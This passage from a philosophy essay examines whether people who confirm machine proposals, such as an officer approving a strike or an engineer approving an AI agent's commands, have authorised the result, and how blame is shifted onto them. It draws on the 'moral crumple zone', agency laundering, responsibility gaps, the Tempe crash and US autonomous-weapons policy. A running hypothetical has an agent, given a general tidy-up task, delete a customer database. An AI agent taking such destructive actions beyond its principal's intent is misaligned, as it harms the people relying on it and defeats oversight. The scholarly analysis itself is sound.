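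All these proposals require the human to be informed as well as to act. They disagree about how much she must know, whether she must have time to deliberate, and whether she must approve each target. Roff and Moyes insist on human judgement over each individual attack, though they accept that the law leaves the boundaries of an "attack" rather open. Horowitz and Scharre accept defensive systems, in use in at least 30 countries, that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot. They also count a fighter pilot as having meaningful control when he relies on sensors to fire at an aircraft he can't see, with only seconds to decide. On their account, the officer's haste and her reliance on a machine would not disqualify her by themselves, but it would matter what else she knew. The pilot combines his sensor readings with what he knows of the weapon,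 the likely targets and the overall situation. If the officer had only the summary, she was not much better placed than the person watching the light bulb.

### Whether a confirmer needs the power to refuse

None of these lists includes freedom from pressure to say yes, which consent theory requires. A well-known argument by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt casts doubt on the seemingly natural further claim that someone who could not have refused has authorised nothing. In his 1969 example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

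Guidance control is consistent with this verdict. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain, we imagine other situations only to test the mechanism that actually operated, and the agent need not be able to bring them about. Jones acted on his own deliberation, which responded to reasons.

To apply the argument to a confirmer, suppose someone has secretly rewired the officer's terminal so that "refuse" also launches the missile. This time she has excellent information and approves the strike after careful thought. She is responsible for deciding to approve it, but she has not confirmed the strike, because it would have gone ahead whatever she said.

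A case closer to Frankfurt's would interfere with the officer rather than the terminal, perhaps through a device that would make her press "approve" if she began to hesitate. She never hesitates, so the device never acts. I think Frankfurt is right about her responsibility, and it is hard to deny that she exercised her judgement. But her superiors would be badly mistaken to rely on her as a safeguard. Her review makes the people on the road safer only if she would stop a strike that was wrong, and the device would prevent her from doing so.

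The power to refuse therefore matters more for protecting people than for judging the confirmer afterwards. When we judge her, we mostly want to know why she said yes. Frankfurt thought that a person is not responsible if he acted only because he could not do otherwise, and Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse. An officer who approves every request because her commander punishes refusals has that excuse, but she would not have it if she had never noticed the pressure and had approved for good reasons.

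### Whether ordinary people could meet the conditions

A more practical objection is that the conditions are so strict that people often fail to meet them even when no machine is involved. Soldiers who storm a building may have a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in front of them is a combatant. Pilots bomb targets that other people selected. Patients sign forms they don't understand, and Faden and Beauchamp report a survey in which 21 per cent of Americans said they had no idea what "informed consent" meant. If none of these people authorises anything, the standard seems too high to be useful.

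Part of the reply is that the conditions are less demanding than the objection implies. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial understanding, not full understanding, and think doctors often obtain it. The soldier in the doorway has almost no time, but he can see the person he is about to shoot. If that person is holding a child instead of a rifle, a well-trained soldier may well hold his fire. His mechanism responds to the reason that matters, faster than he could explain it. The officer had perhaps a hundred times longer to decide, but nothing comparable to respond to.

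The pilot raises a different issue because he relies on other people's judgement, which Horowitz and Scharre allow. Lawyers, staff and commanders may have examined the target before he took off, and each is accountable for their own part, although the pilot must not trust them blindly. This division of labour can fail when a person confirms a machine's proposal. If the officer relied on a system that had selected the vehicle by itself, she could not rely on another person's judgement of that vehicle, because no one earlier in the chain had made one.

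Many ordinary signatures fail the conditions, and defenders of the view can accept this. A signature on an unread contract can be effective in the institutional sense without being an autonomous authorisation.

The housing officer is a harder case for defenders of this view, because the surveyor's false report misled him about the most important fact. If authorisation required true beliefs about every important fact, he would not have authorised the demolition, and neither would anyone else who acted on bad advice from a source that seemed reliable. Defenders therefore have to say that he understood enough because he knew what he was ordering and had good grounds for believing it was justified. That seems reasonable, but the officer in the strike case might then say the same, if her system had an excellent record and she knew it. The one-line summary would be a poor basis for judgement on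 its own, but a better one if she had good reason to trust it.

The view needs a threshold, but its defenders have not agreed on one and use words such as "substantial", "adequate" and "sufficient". Roff and Moyes say that setting the threshold is a political choice. This vagueness does not defeat the view, because many useful standards are imprecise in borderline cases, and an officer who knows nothing about the system's record falls below any plausible threshold.

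The engineer's case is a more serious problem for this view, which holds that he did not authorise the deletion because he did not read the command. A more diligent colleague who read it and approved it anyway would have authorised it, so the engineer appears to benefit from his carelessness. Defenders can answer that he is still responsible for the loss because it resulted from his decision to stop reading. But his employer set up the approval step so that somebody would decide whether each command should run, and on this view nobody decided whether the sixtieth should.

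## The view that confirmation puts blame on the wrong person

Critics of confirmation think it often serves less to have someone judge an action than to protect the designers, commanders or firms behind the system, who can point to the person who said yes when something goes wrong. That person then takes more blame than her control over the outcome justifies.

This is a claim about how institutions use confirmation, so someone can accept it whatever they think authorisation requires. It conflicts most directly with the view that the last person to approve an act should answer for it. Defenders of that view see it as an advantage that the confirmer is easy to identify, but critics think this is why she gets blamed for other people's mistakes.

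### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. But the valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out. A backup supply failed because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed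 the mistake. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote that, without the human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they acted on false information from a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chose not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

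*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a military example. In 2017, the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen noticing. The display showed which station was steering, but in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

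These cases show that blame can fall on operators in this way, but not how often it does. Elish chose well-known accidents and studied public perceptions more than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. She points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

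### What the human is there to do

A confirmer may serve some purposes but not others. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators might want a human in the loop to fill. She might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, or protect the dignity of the people affected. She might be there to be held accountable, or to show that somebody has done something about the risks. She might also slow the machine down, preserve a human job, or help users deal with the system. Regulators rarely say which of these roles they want filled, so it is hard to judge whether the human is doing her job.

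The officer in the invented strike case is easy to hold accountable because the system records her approval, but she is in a poor position to correct errors. According to Crootof and colleagues, a human can legitimately be responsible for the final decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Otherwise she may be only a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Tim Hwang for a person who takes on legal and moral liability without any real ability to affect the result.

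This can happen without anyone planning it. A commander might add the approval step hoping that officers would catch mistakes, then shorten the time limit as requests increased. Officers would then be less able to correct errors but just as accountable for them.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government and made two claims about them.

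The first is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies require. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its errors. Policymakers try to help by requiring explanations or training. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. When people did override the algorithms, their changes tended to make decisions worse.

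This claim is probably too strong if it means that human review is useless. Michigan once used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 per cent when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate, but the reviewers may well have prevented some false accusations.

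Green's second claim is that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems. They reassure the public that a dubious algorithm is safe, and they shift accountability from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, the police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. As Green points out, the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a technology known to be inaccurate on Black faces, in the US city with the largest share of Black residents. The chief admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

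The second claim partly holds even if the first is exaggerated. Green thinks human oversight would make leaders less accountable even if it worked well as quality control, because attention would still go to the operators. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This would put the leaders' own decision on record before an operator had to confirm any action, though it wouldn't stop the operator from making a mistake.

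### Agency laundering

A leader may also use an approval step to avoid explaining her own decisions. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, gives the example of a university department head who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but doesn't want to face its supporters. She appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it. When the supporters complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

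Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by comparison with money laundering. A person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for something, gives another person or process a causal part in it, and presents that person or process as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This obscures her own part, so she fails to account properly for things she ought to answer for. The wrong is that she has prevented her colleagues from demanding her actual reasons. It is separate from any harm in the decision itself, since abolishing the subject might have been reasonable.

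The definition also covers people who shift blame onto a confirmer, though most of their examples involve shifting it onto a machine. Suppose the officer's commander knows that 30 seconds and one line of text are not enough to judge a target. If he answers questions about the dead civilians by saying that a trained officer approved the strike, he has done much the same as the head of department. The officer can launder her agency too, by saying that the system identified the target when she had good reason to doubt it.

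Delegation isn't always agency laundering. If the head of department had set up the committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would only have to explain why she set it up. A commander who openly told his superiors that officers could not check the targets would not be laundering his agency, though he might still be treating the officers unfairly.

A court case shows that one of these criticisms can hold without the other. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they also relied on other factors and the estimate did not determine the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids agency laundering, because it makes clear that the judge is responsible for the sentence. Green thinks the court used judicial discretion to excuse a tool that it did not fully trust. Both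 can be right, because an institution can be entirely open about who is responsible and still give that person a task she can't do.

### The responsibility gap

So far, the critics have assumed that blame taken off the confirmer would belong to someone else. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that it might belong to nobody. Rubel and colleagues give one of his examples, a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child. The toy changes its own rules of behaviour as it learns, so neither its maker nor its owner may have been able to predict what it did. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

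1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines cause harms that none of their makers or users could control or foresee in this way.
3. The machines are not moral agents, so they cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some harms that machines cause.

This becomes a responsibility gap if we add that someone ought to be responsible for such a harm. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine, and argued that none of them could fairly be held responsible for a war crime the weapon committed on its own. Because he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

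A nominal confirmer fails the first premise just as the others do, even though requiring confirmation seems to solve the problem by adding a person who can be responsible. The officer controlled whether the missile flew, but she could not tell whether it would hit a launcher or a lorry. If nobody was responsible for killing the civilians before she joined the process, her uninformed approval doesn't change that, and having her name on the record only makes the gap harder to see.

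Other philosophers deny that there are such gaps, or that they matter much. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that a commander can be responsible for that harm because she is in command, much as she can be for what human subordinates do. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that believers in gaps have not made clear when these gaps arise or why we should worry about them. If the makers of a machine took a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, we can blame them for taking it. If they took every reasonable precaution, the harm looks more like an accident, and we don't usually think every accident is someone's fault.

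People can evade blame by claiming that there is a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that sells Matthias's toy without properly testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the manufacturer then says nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, it is laundering its agency, because it could have done the tests.

The critics' objection to confirmation doesn't depend on whether responsibility gaps exist. The nominal confirmer takes blame that belongs to no one if there is a gap, or at least partly to her commander if Himmelreich is right. The second case seems more common, because somebody usually chose the time limit, the summary and the level of testing.

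### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and the car's systems, and to take over in an emergency.

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down until just before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her.

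Uber had also made several decisions that left her as the last protection. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a report that the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The Safety Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

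The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. In 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

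Vasquez was supervising the car and was never asked to confirm its actions. Someone who confirms an action has the advantage of being prompted when she needs to pay attention. But she also actively approves it, which makes it easier to treat the harm as her doing.

With confirmation too, a company can make a person's attention its last safeguard while doing little to help her stay attentive. The difference in criminal outcomes also carries over, because one employee's lapse fits a criminal charge more easily than a series of corporate decisions. But Vasquez could have looked at the road, and her failure to do so was serious, so she was not simply a scapegoat. The critics are more convincing about Uber's share of the blame than in defending her.

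### How observers divide the blame

Psychologists have tested whether people tend to blame the human when a human and a machine share control. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked participants to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and the researchers varied whether a human or a machine filled each role. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars.

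In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Arnestad, Meyers, Gray and colleagues studied something closer to the officer's "refuse" button, a manual mode that lets a person take control from an AI system. In several experiments, observers blamed the person more for the system's mistake if it had a manual mode, even when the person had no time or ability to use it. Participants generally wanted a manual mode for themselves, although it would expose them to more blame.

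People don't always hold the human solely responsible, however. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, in *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023), compared car warning systems with and without AI. Participants treated the AI system as sharing responsibility with the driver, though it only gave warnings and they regarded it as a tool. But they gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver had one.

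All three sets of experiments used imaginary cases, mostly about cars, so we can't assume that military investigators or judges would respond in the same way. But the results make it less likely that Elish's examples are isolated cases. The result about manual modes, in particular, counts against the view that adding a "refuse" button must be fair to the person who has to use it.

### Whether the confirmer would still look

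The best reply to the critics is that a confirmer who knows she will not be blamed has less reason to check what she approves. If the engineer could tell his employer that the designers should be blamed for every bad command, he might approve the next sixty even faster, and his confirmation would then mean as little as the critics say it already does.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) shares much of the critics' diagnosis but does not excuse the operators. She thinks that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, but that people remain responsible when they use autonomous systems. Militaries already have rules for assigning responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash, and she expects them to make similar rules for commanders and operators of these systems.

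The critics can accept that fear of blame can make a person read a command that is on her screen. But it can't give her information that the screen doesn't show. If she has no way to find out more, the threat of blame only gives her a reason to refuse everything. It may also give the people who could improve her screen less reason to do so, because they can expect her to take the blame. Holding each person responsible in proportion to their control would preserve her reason to check commands and give those people a reason to show her the information she needs. Complete immunity, which some laws give to certain human supervisors, goes further than the critics' argument requires.

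The critics' view therefore fits the officer much better than the engineer. The officer resembles the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on misleading information from a system other people had designed. Most of the blame for the strike should go to whoever decided that one line and 30 seconds were enough, provided they knew or should have known how often the system was wrong. If they had tested it thoroughly and the error was rare, there may be little blame for anyone.

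The engineer is more like Vasquez. He could have prevented the harm by paying attention, and it is fair to blame him for his inattention, but not for the missing backup or the fifty-nine needless requests.

We cannot establish who authorised either act by moving the blame to someone else. A commander can deserve blame for a reckless approval process without having authorised this particular strike, just as the surveyor deserved most of the blame for the demolition but had no power to order it. If the officer did not authorise the strike by saying yes, the critics still have to say whether anyone else did.

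## The view that authorisation is given before the final step

A tenant who sets up a standing order for her rent decides once, and her bank then pays it every month. She doesn't approve the June payment separately and may not think about it, but nobody would say the bank paid it without her authority.

On the fourth view, many strikes and agent actions are like the June payment. The people in charge authorise the act when they choose the objective, the area, the time limits and the permitted targets, and the machine then carries out their decision. The critics of confirmation left open who authorised the act if the confirmer did not. On this view, the people who set those terms did. A final confirmation is unnecessary, because the act is already authorised. It is also insufficient. The officer had only the authority her commander had passed down to her, so if he had ruled out all strikes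 on that road, her approval would not have authorised one.

### Extending a will and handing it over

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends this view for the hardest case, a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that people can still keep meaningful human control over it. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks control depends on the policy loop.

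He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Someone who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out on heavy machinery. She can rule out some other errors by limiting its range and flying time, loading a list of markings that it must not attack, and requiring several sensors to agree before it fires. If she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in "grid square D-14" and launches a weapon that can do so, each of those vehicles is destroyed because she willed it.

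Wood calls such a weapon a will-extending system. The person who deploys it authorises every attack within the limits she has set, and she does so at launch, which is her last chance to change them. She must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, but she need not be certain. If enemies are firing from a building and a soldier throws a grenade into it, the soldier controls the grenade even though civilians may be inside. Similarly, Wood thinks that a mistaken strike on a bulldozer would not show that the person who deployed the weapon lacked control, provided she knew of the risk at launch.

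A will-offloading system is one to which people hand over their judgement. Wood's main example is the decision-support system. The machine makes its recommendation first, which influences everything the person thinks afterwards, and people who trust the machine more than themselves start to defer to it. They may still approve every strike, but Wood thinks they are no longer in control. He accepts that good design and training can prevent this. His account still implies that a weapon nobody supervises can be under firmer human control than one that fires only when somebody confirms.

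Wood's idea of control is undemanding, however. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is merely using it criminally. He also rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. His example is his office thermostat, which keeps the room at the temperature he chose even when the cold might make a visiting colleague ill. Wood says he still controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten his colleague. This seems right about who is to blame for the cold, but it doesn't show that a person has authorised everything she controls, since the man with the gun controls it but has no authority to permit anyone's death.

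How carefully people use a system also affects whether it extends their will. According to Just Security, Scale AI has described AI agents that would propose courses of action to commanders. If a commander accepted a machine's choice of area and targets without examining it, her confirmation would be nominal too, and it would cover dozens of strikes instead of one.

### Authority divided between roles

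In a real operation, several people usually set the limits. Wood, citing Merel Ekelhof's 2019 work, says that operating procedures, limits on deployment and targeting parameters give people complex and sometimes distributed control over weapons. If control is spread over the targeting process, there may be no single moment when someone authorises the strike. Staff who write the standing procedures make some of the decisions long before the operation. Planners make more when they choose the area and the kind of target, and whoever releases the weapon makes the rest.

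Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, works out who is responsible when people divide a decision like this. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video and concludes that he is, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller calls the killing a joint action because each person does their part to reach a shared end, and they depend on one another to reach it. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Those who studied the video answer for the judgement that he was burying a bomb, the commander for accepting it and ordering the strike, and the operator for firing. Their shares of responsibility need not be equal, and Miller would usually punish a commander more severely than a subordinate.

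Miller also separates the decision before a raid that Osama bin Laden is the target from the decision during the raid that the man in front of the soldiers is bin Laden. A weapon with a human on the loop can make the second decision by itself, within the limits of the first. The commanders are then jointly responsible for deciding to deploy it.

When many enemy aircraft attack at once, the crew can't judge each one, but they can judge whether to let the weapon start and when to stop it, and Miller thinks this may be enough. He finds it harder to justify such a weapon against a single attacker with civilians close by, when the crew have an override button but no time to judge soundly whether to use it. If commanders deploy the weapon anyway, Miller holds them responsible for the outcome.

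Miller disagrees with Wood about weapons that nobody can override. He would prohibit them because, he argues, only people can understand and act on moral principles. He also finds it difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. At least one military reason is that an enemy can cut off radio control. Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, which can reportedly choose and attack targets where this has happened. Miller's moral objection still applies to such a drone.

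### Directives written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) looks for a way to authorise actions that will happen too fast for anyone to follow or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves. Devitt proposes that a commander write an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system, setting out what the system may and may not do.

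The commander would first work through the system's decisions in simulation, slowed down or sped up to a human pace. She would need to know how the system reasons and what makes it stop, and experts would advise her on the likely outcomes. If her staff gave her only part of the relevant information, she would not be morally responsible for what followed, much as misleading information can invalidate a patient's directive. Medical directives also carry more legal weight when they result from sustained discussion with doctors rather than a single conversation.

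Devitt admits that the medical precedent has a poor record. Patients' conditions change quickly, families and doctors struggle to discuss every possibility in enough depth, and plenty of evidence shows that directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. She replies that people can limit a machine to the functions they can plan for, and that the machine's side of the agreement will not change.

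That second feature is useful only while the plan is still a good one. A patient's directive takes effect because she can no longer speak for herself, but a commander usually can, and she may know more an hour after launch than she did when she signed. If someone can still reach the system, her earlier decision should not prevail over what she has since learned.

### What the US directive requires

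The US government's policy on autonomous weapons is close to this view. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require an operator to approve each shot manually. Just Security points out that operators need not be in constant control, and that in 2016 US diplomats described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the setting.

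Much of the required judgement happens well before a weapon is fired. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, although weapons that defend a base or ship under an operator's supervision are generally exempt. Those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon, or operate it, must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

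But the directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that merely recommends targets may fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security likewise doubts that definitions centred on the weapon will work if the autonomy lies elsewhere in the process leading to a strike.

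The gap matters for the officer because semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, need no senior review under the directive if they have no autonomous mode. If approving a machine's suggestion counts as selecting a target, an approval step like hers can help exempt a system from that review.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to CSIS, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the memorandum as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported in June points towards less supervision. According to NDTV, it says the speed of future warfare may require "completely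 autonomous systems".

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system. It would also require records of how the system selected its targets. A simpler House version would leave more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. The Senate text would apparently rule out the weapons Wood defends, which nobody can stop after launch, but it would not require a person to confirm each shot.

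### The armoured ambulance

How much can one general order authorise? Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in a named area between noon and two o'clock. At one o'clock, enemy medics paint red crosses on a troop carrier and start using it only to carry the wounded. The weapon destroys it at half past one.

On this view, a commander who orders the destruction of tanks in an area authorises an attack on any tank that enters while the order is in force. She need not have seen the tank, because it is the kind of target she meant to destroy. Similarly, a tenant who sets up automatic rent payments authorises each one without having to think about it every month.

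The ambulance fits the order's wording equally well, since it is an armoured vehicle in the right place at the right time. But the commander chose those words because armoured vehicles are normally used for fighting. Miller argues that people can program machines to follow only non-moral stand-ins, such as the colour of a uniform, for moral requirements. "Armoured vehicle" is such a stand-in for "legitimate target", and at one o'clock it stopped being accurate for this vehicle. A human gunner who saw the red crosses and held his fire would have acted closer to what the commander meant than the weapon did.

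The commander's authority is also limited. The laws of war protect vehicles used only to carry the wounded, so she could not lawfully have permitted an attack on this one if she had known what it was. Describing her targets more broadly doesn't give her that authority.

A general permission therefore covers a particular act if the act fits the permission's description, the reasons for choosing that description still apply, and the person who gave the permission could have permitted the act had she known the facts. The tank meets all three conditions, but the ambulance meets only the first.

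This treats the commander's general order more strictly than the housing officer's order in the demolition case. The officer authorised the destruction of a house that he would have spared if he had known it was sound, because he specified that house and left no doubt about which building he meant. The commander specified only a kind of vehicle and left the weapon to find examples, so we can only tell whether she meant to include an unusual one by asking why she chose that kind.

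She may still be responsible for the strike. If she had heard that morning that the enemy was turning troop carriers into ambulances, and she changed nothing, she took a serious risk with the lives of the people inside. Wood would add that she controlled the weapon throughout. She can have taken that risk and kept control without having authorised the strike. If nobody could have foreseen the conversion, the strike is closer to an accident.

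By contrast, the more precisely a commander identifies her target, the sooner events can make her order out of date. In an example from Just Security, a swarm of drones sets out to attack a particular formation of tanks that a patrol aircraft found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. An order to attack "armoured vehicles" would still cover each tank, but an order to attack that formation might not.

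### Tighter limits and the duty to suspend

Supporters of the view can reply that the ambulance case shows only that the commander set poor limits. She could have allowed 20 minutes instead of two hours, or chosen an area far from any aid station. She could also have put the red cross on the list of markings that rule out an attack.

These limits would help, but they depend on what the weapon can detect. An ambulance converted from a troop carrier still looks much like one on radar and makes much the same noise, so the list of markings would be useless without a camera. Smoke or mud might hide the markings from the camera. Planners can write exceptions only for the dangers they think of, which is also much of the trouble with medical directives.

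The other part of the reply is a duty to suspend. Someone who has given a general permission should withdraw it on learning that it no longer serves its purpose. Directive 3000.09 applies a version of this duty to the weapon itself. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. In the scattered tanks case, the drones could report that the formation had gone and wait for instructions.

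In the ambulance case, the weapon would report nothing, because it would detect no departure from the plan. A person has to hear about the conversion and call off the attack, so somebody must be on duty between noon and two who receives reports from the area and has the power to stop the weapon. As long as that person could stop it and has good reason not to, the original permission still has human support.

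Nobody can do this for a weapon that cannot be recalled. The commander has to do all her thinking before launch, and should set a period so short that news arriving during it is unlikely to matter. This is often reasonable for a missile in flight for three minutes, but much harder to defend over two hours on a road that ambulances might use. In the longer case, Miller's insistence on an override looks better than Wood's willingness to do without one.

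The duty to suspend also means that unusual cases again require confirmation. When a weapon stops and waits for input, its operator must decide whether to let it continue, perhaps in a hurry and with little information. She has one advantage over the officer, since she knows from the request that something has departed from the plan.

### The engineer's instructions and the officer's commander

The engineer gave a general permission when he told his agent to tidy the servers. It covered deleting old log files he had never heard of, but not the customer database, because he wanted the company to keep its records. If his careless approval of the sixtieth command did not authorise deleting the database either, then nobody authorised it, although several people may be responsible for it.

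The view is most practical in this case, because somebody had given the agent an account that could delete the database. Wood points out that a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. An account without the right to delete customer records would have set a similar limit, and it would have worked whether or not the engineer was paying attention. It would also have made many of his fifty-nine earlier approvals unnecessary. He could instead have approved a plan for the whole job, though this helps only if people actually reject bad plans. Whoever set up the account shares responsibility with him, as does whoever left the company without a backup.

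In the officer's case, the view looks to the commander who put the system into service and decided which vehicles it should look for, where, and on what evidence. If he had tested it and knew how often it mistook lorries for launchers, he may have authorised strikes on launchers while accepting some risk of mistakes. The lorry was not a launcher, so his permission didn't extend to it, but he has to answer for the risk. (Whether a court could convict him as a commander is a separate matter.)

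If the commander and his officers instead left the checking to each other, they had, in Wood's terms, handed over their judgement to the machine, and the strike was not an extension of anyone's will. The commander would be responsible for that arrangement.

Miller would still hold the officer partly to blame. In his account of a strike with a human in the loop, an analyst checks the machine's suggestion against further close-up images before the commander gives an order, and nobody did this for her. But he also thinks an operator should not fire if there is too little time to consult the commander. By that rule, she should have let the request lapse, despite the risks of refusing. Her commander could have spared her the choice by deciding beforehand what she should do when she could not tell.

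## Do people exercise judgement when they confirm strikes? The experiments

Each of the four views assumes something about what people do when a machine proposes a target. If soldiers accept almost every proposal, requiring their approval adds little except someone to blame. If they usually examine each proposal and refuse the bad ones, the officer's case is unusual, and a better screen might have prevented it.

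Scholars of law and ethics have often assumed the first. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that they have repeated this assumption, without knowing whether it is true, so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom". Several researchers, including Shereshevsky, have now tested it, with rather different results.

### Deferring, refusing and judging

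A confirmer who exercises judgement approves good proposals and refuses bad ones, so the number of refusals alone is a poor measure of judgement. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, 90 of them on real launchers and 10 on civilian lorries. One officer approves them all. A second distrusts machines and refuses 20 at random, which on average spares two lorries and 18 launchers. A third looks closely and refuses eight lorries and two launchers. The second officer refuses twice as many strikes as the third, but she is no better than the first at telling a lorry from a launcher.

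To tell these officers apart, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong, so they usually include some deliberate errors. They can then count how often people follow wrong recommendations, which is a sign of automation bias, and how often people reject correct ones, which may be a sign of algorithm aversion.

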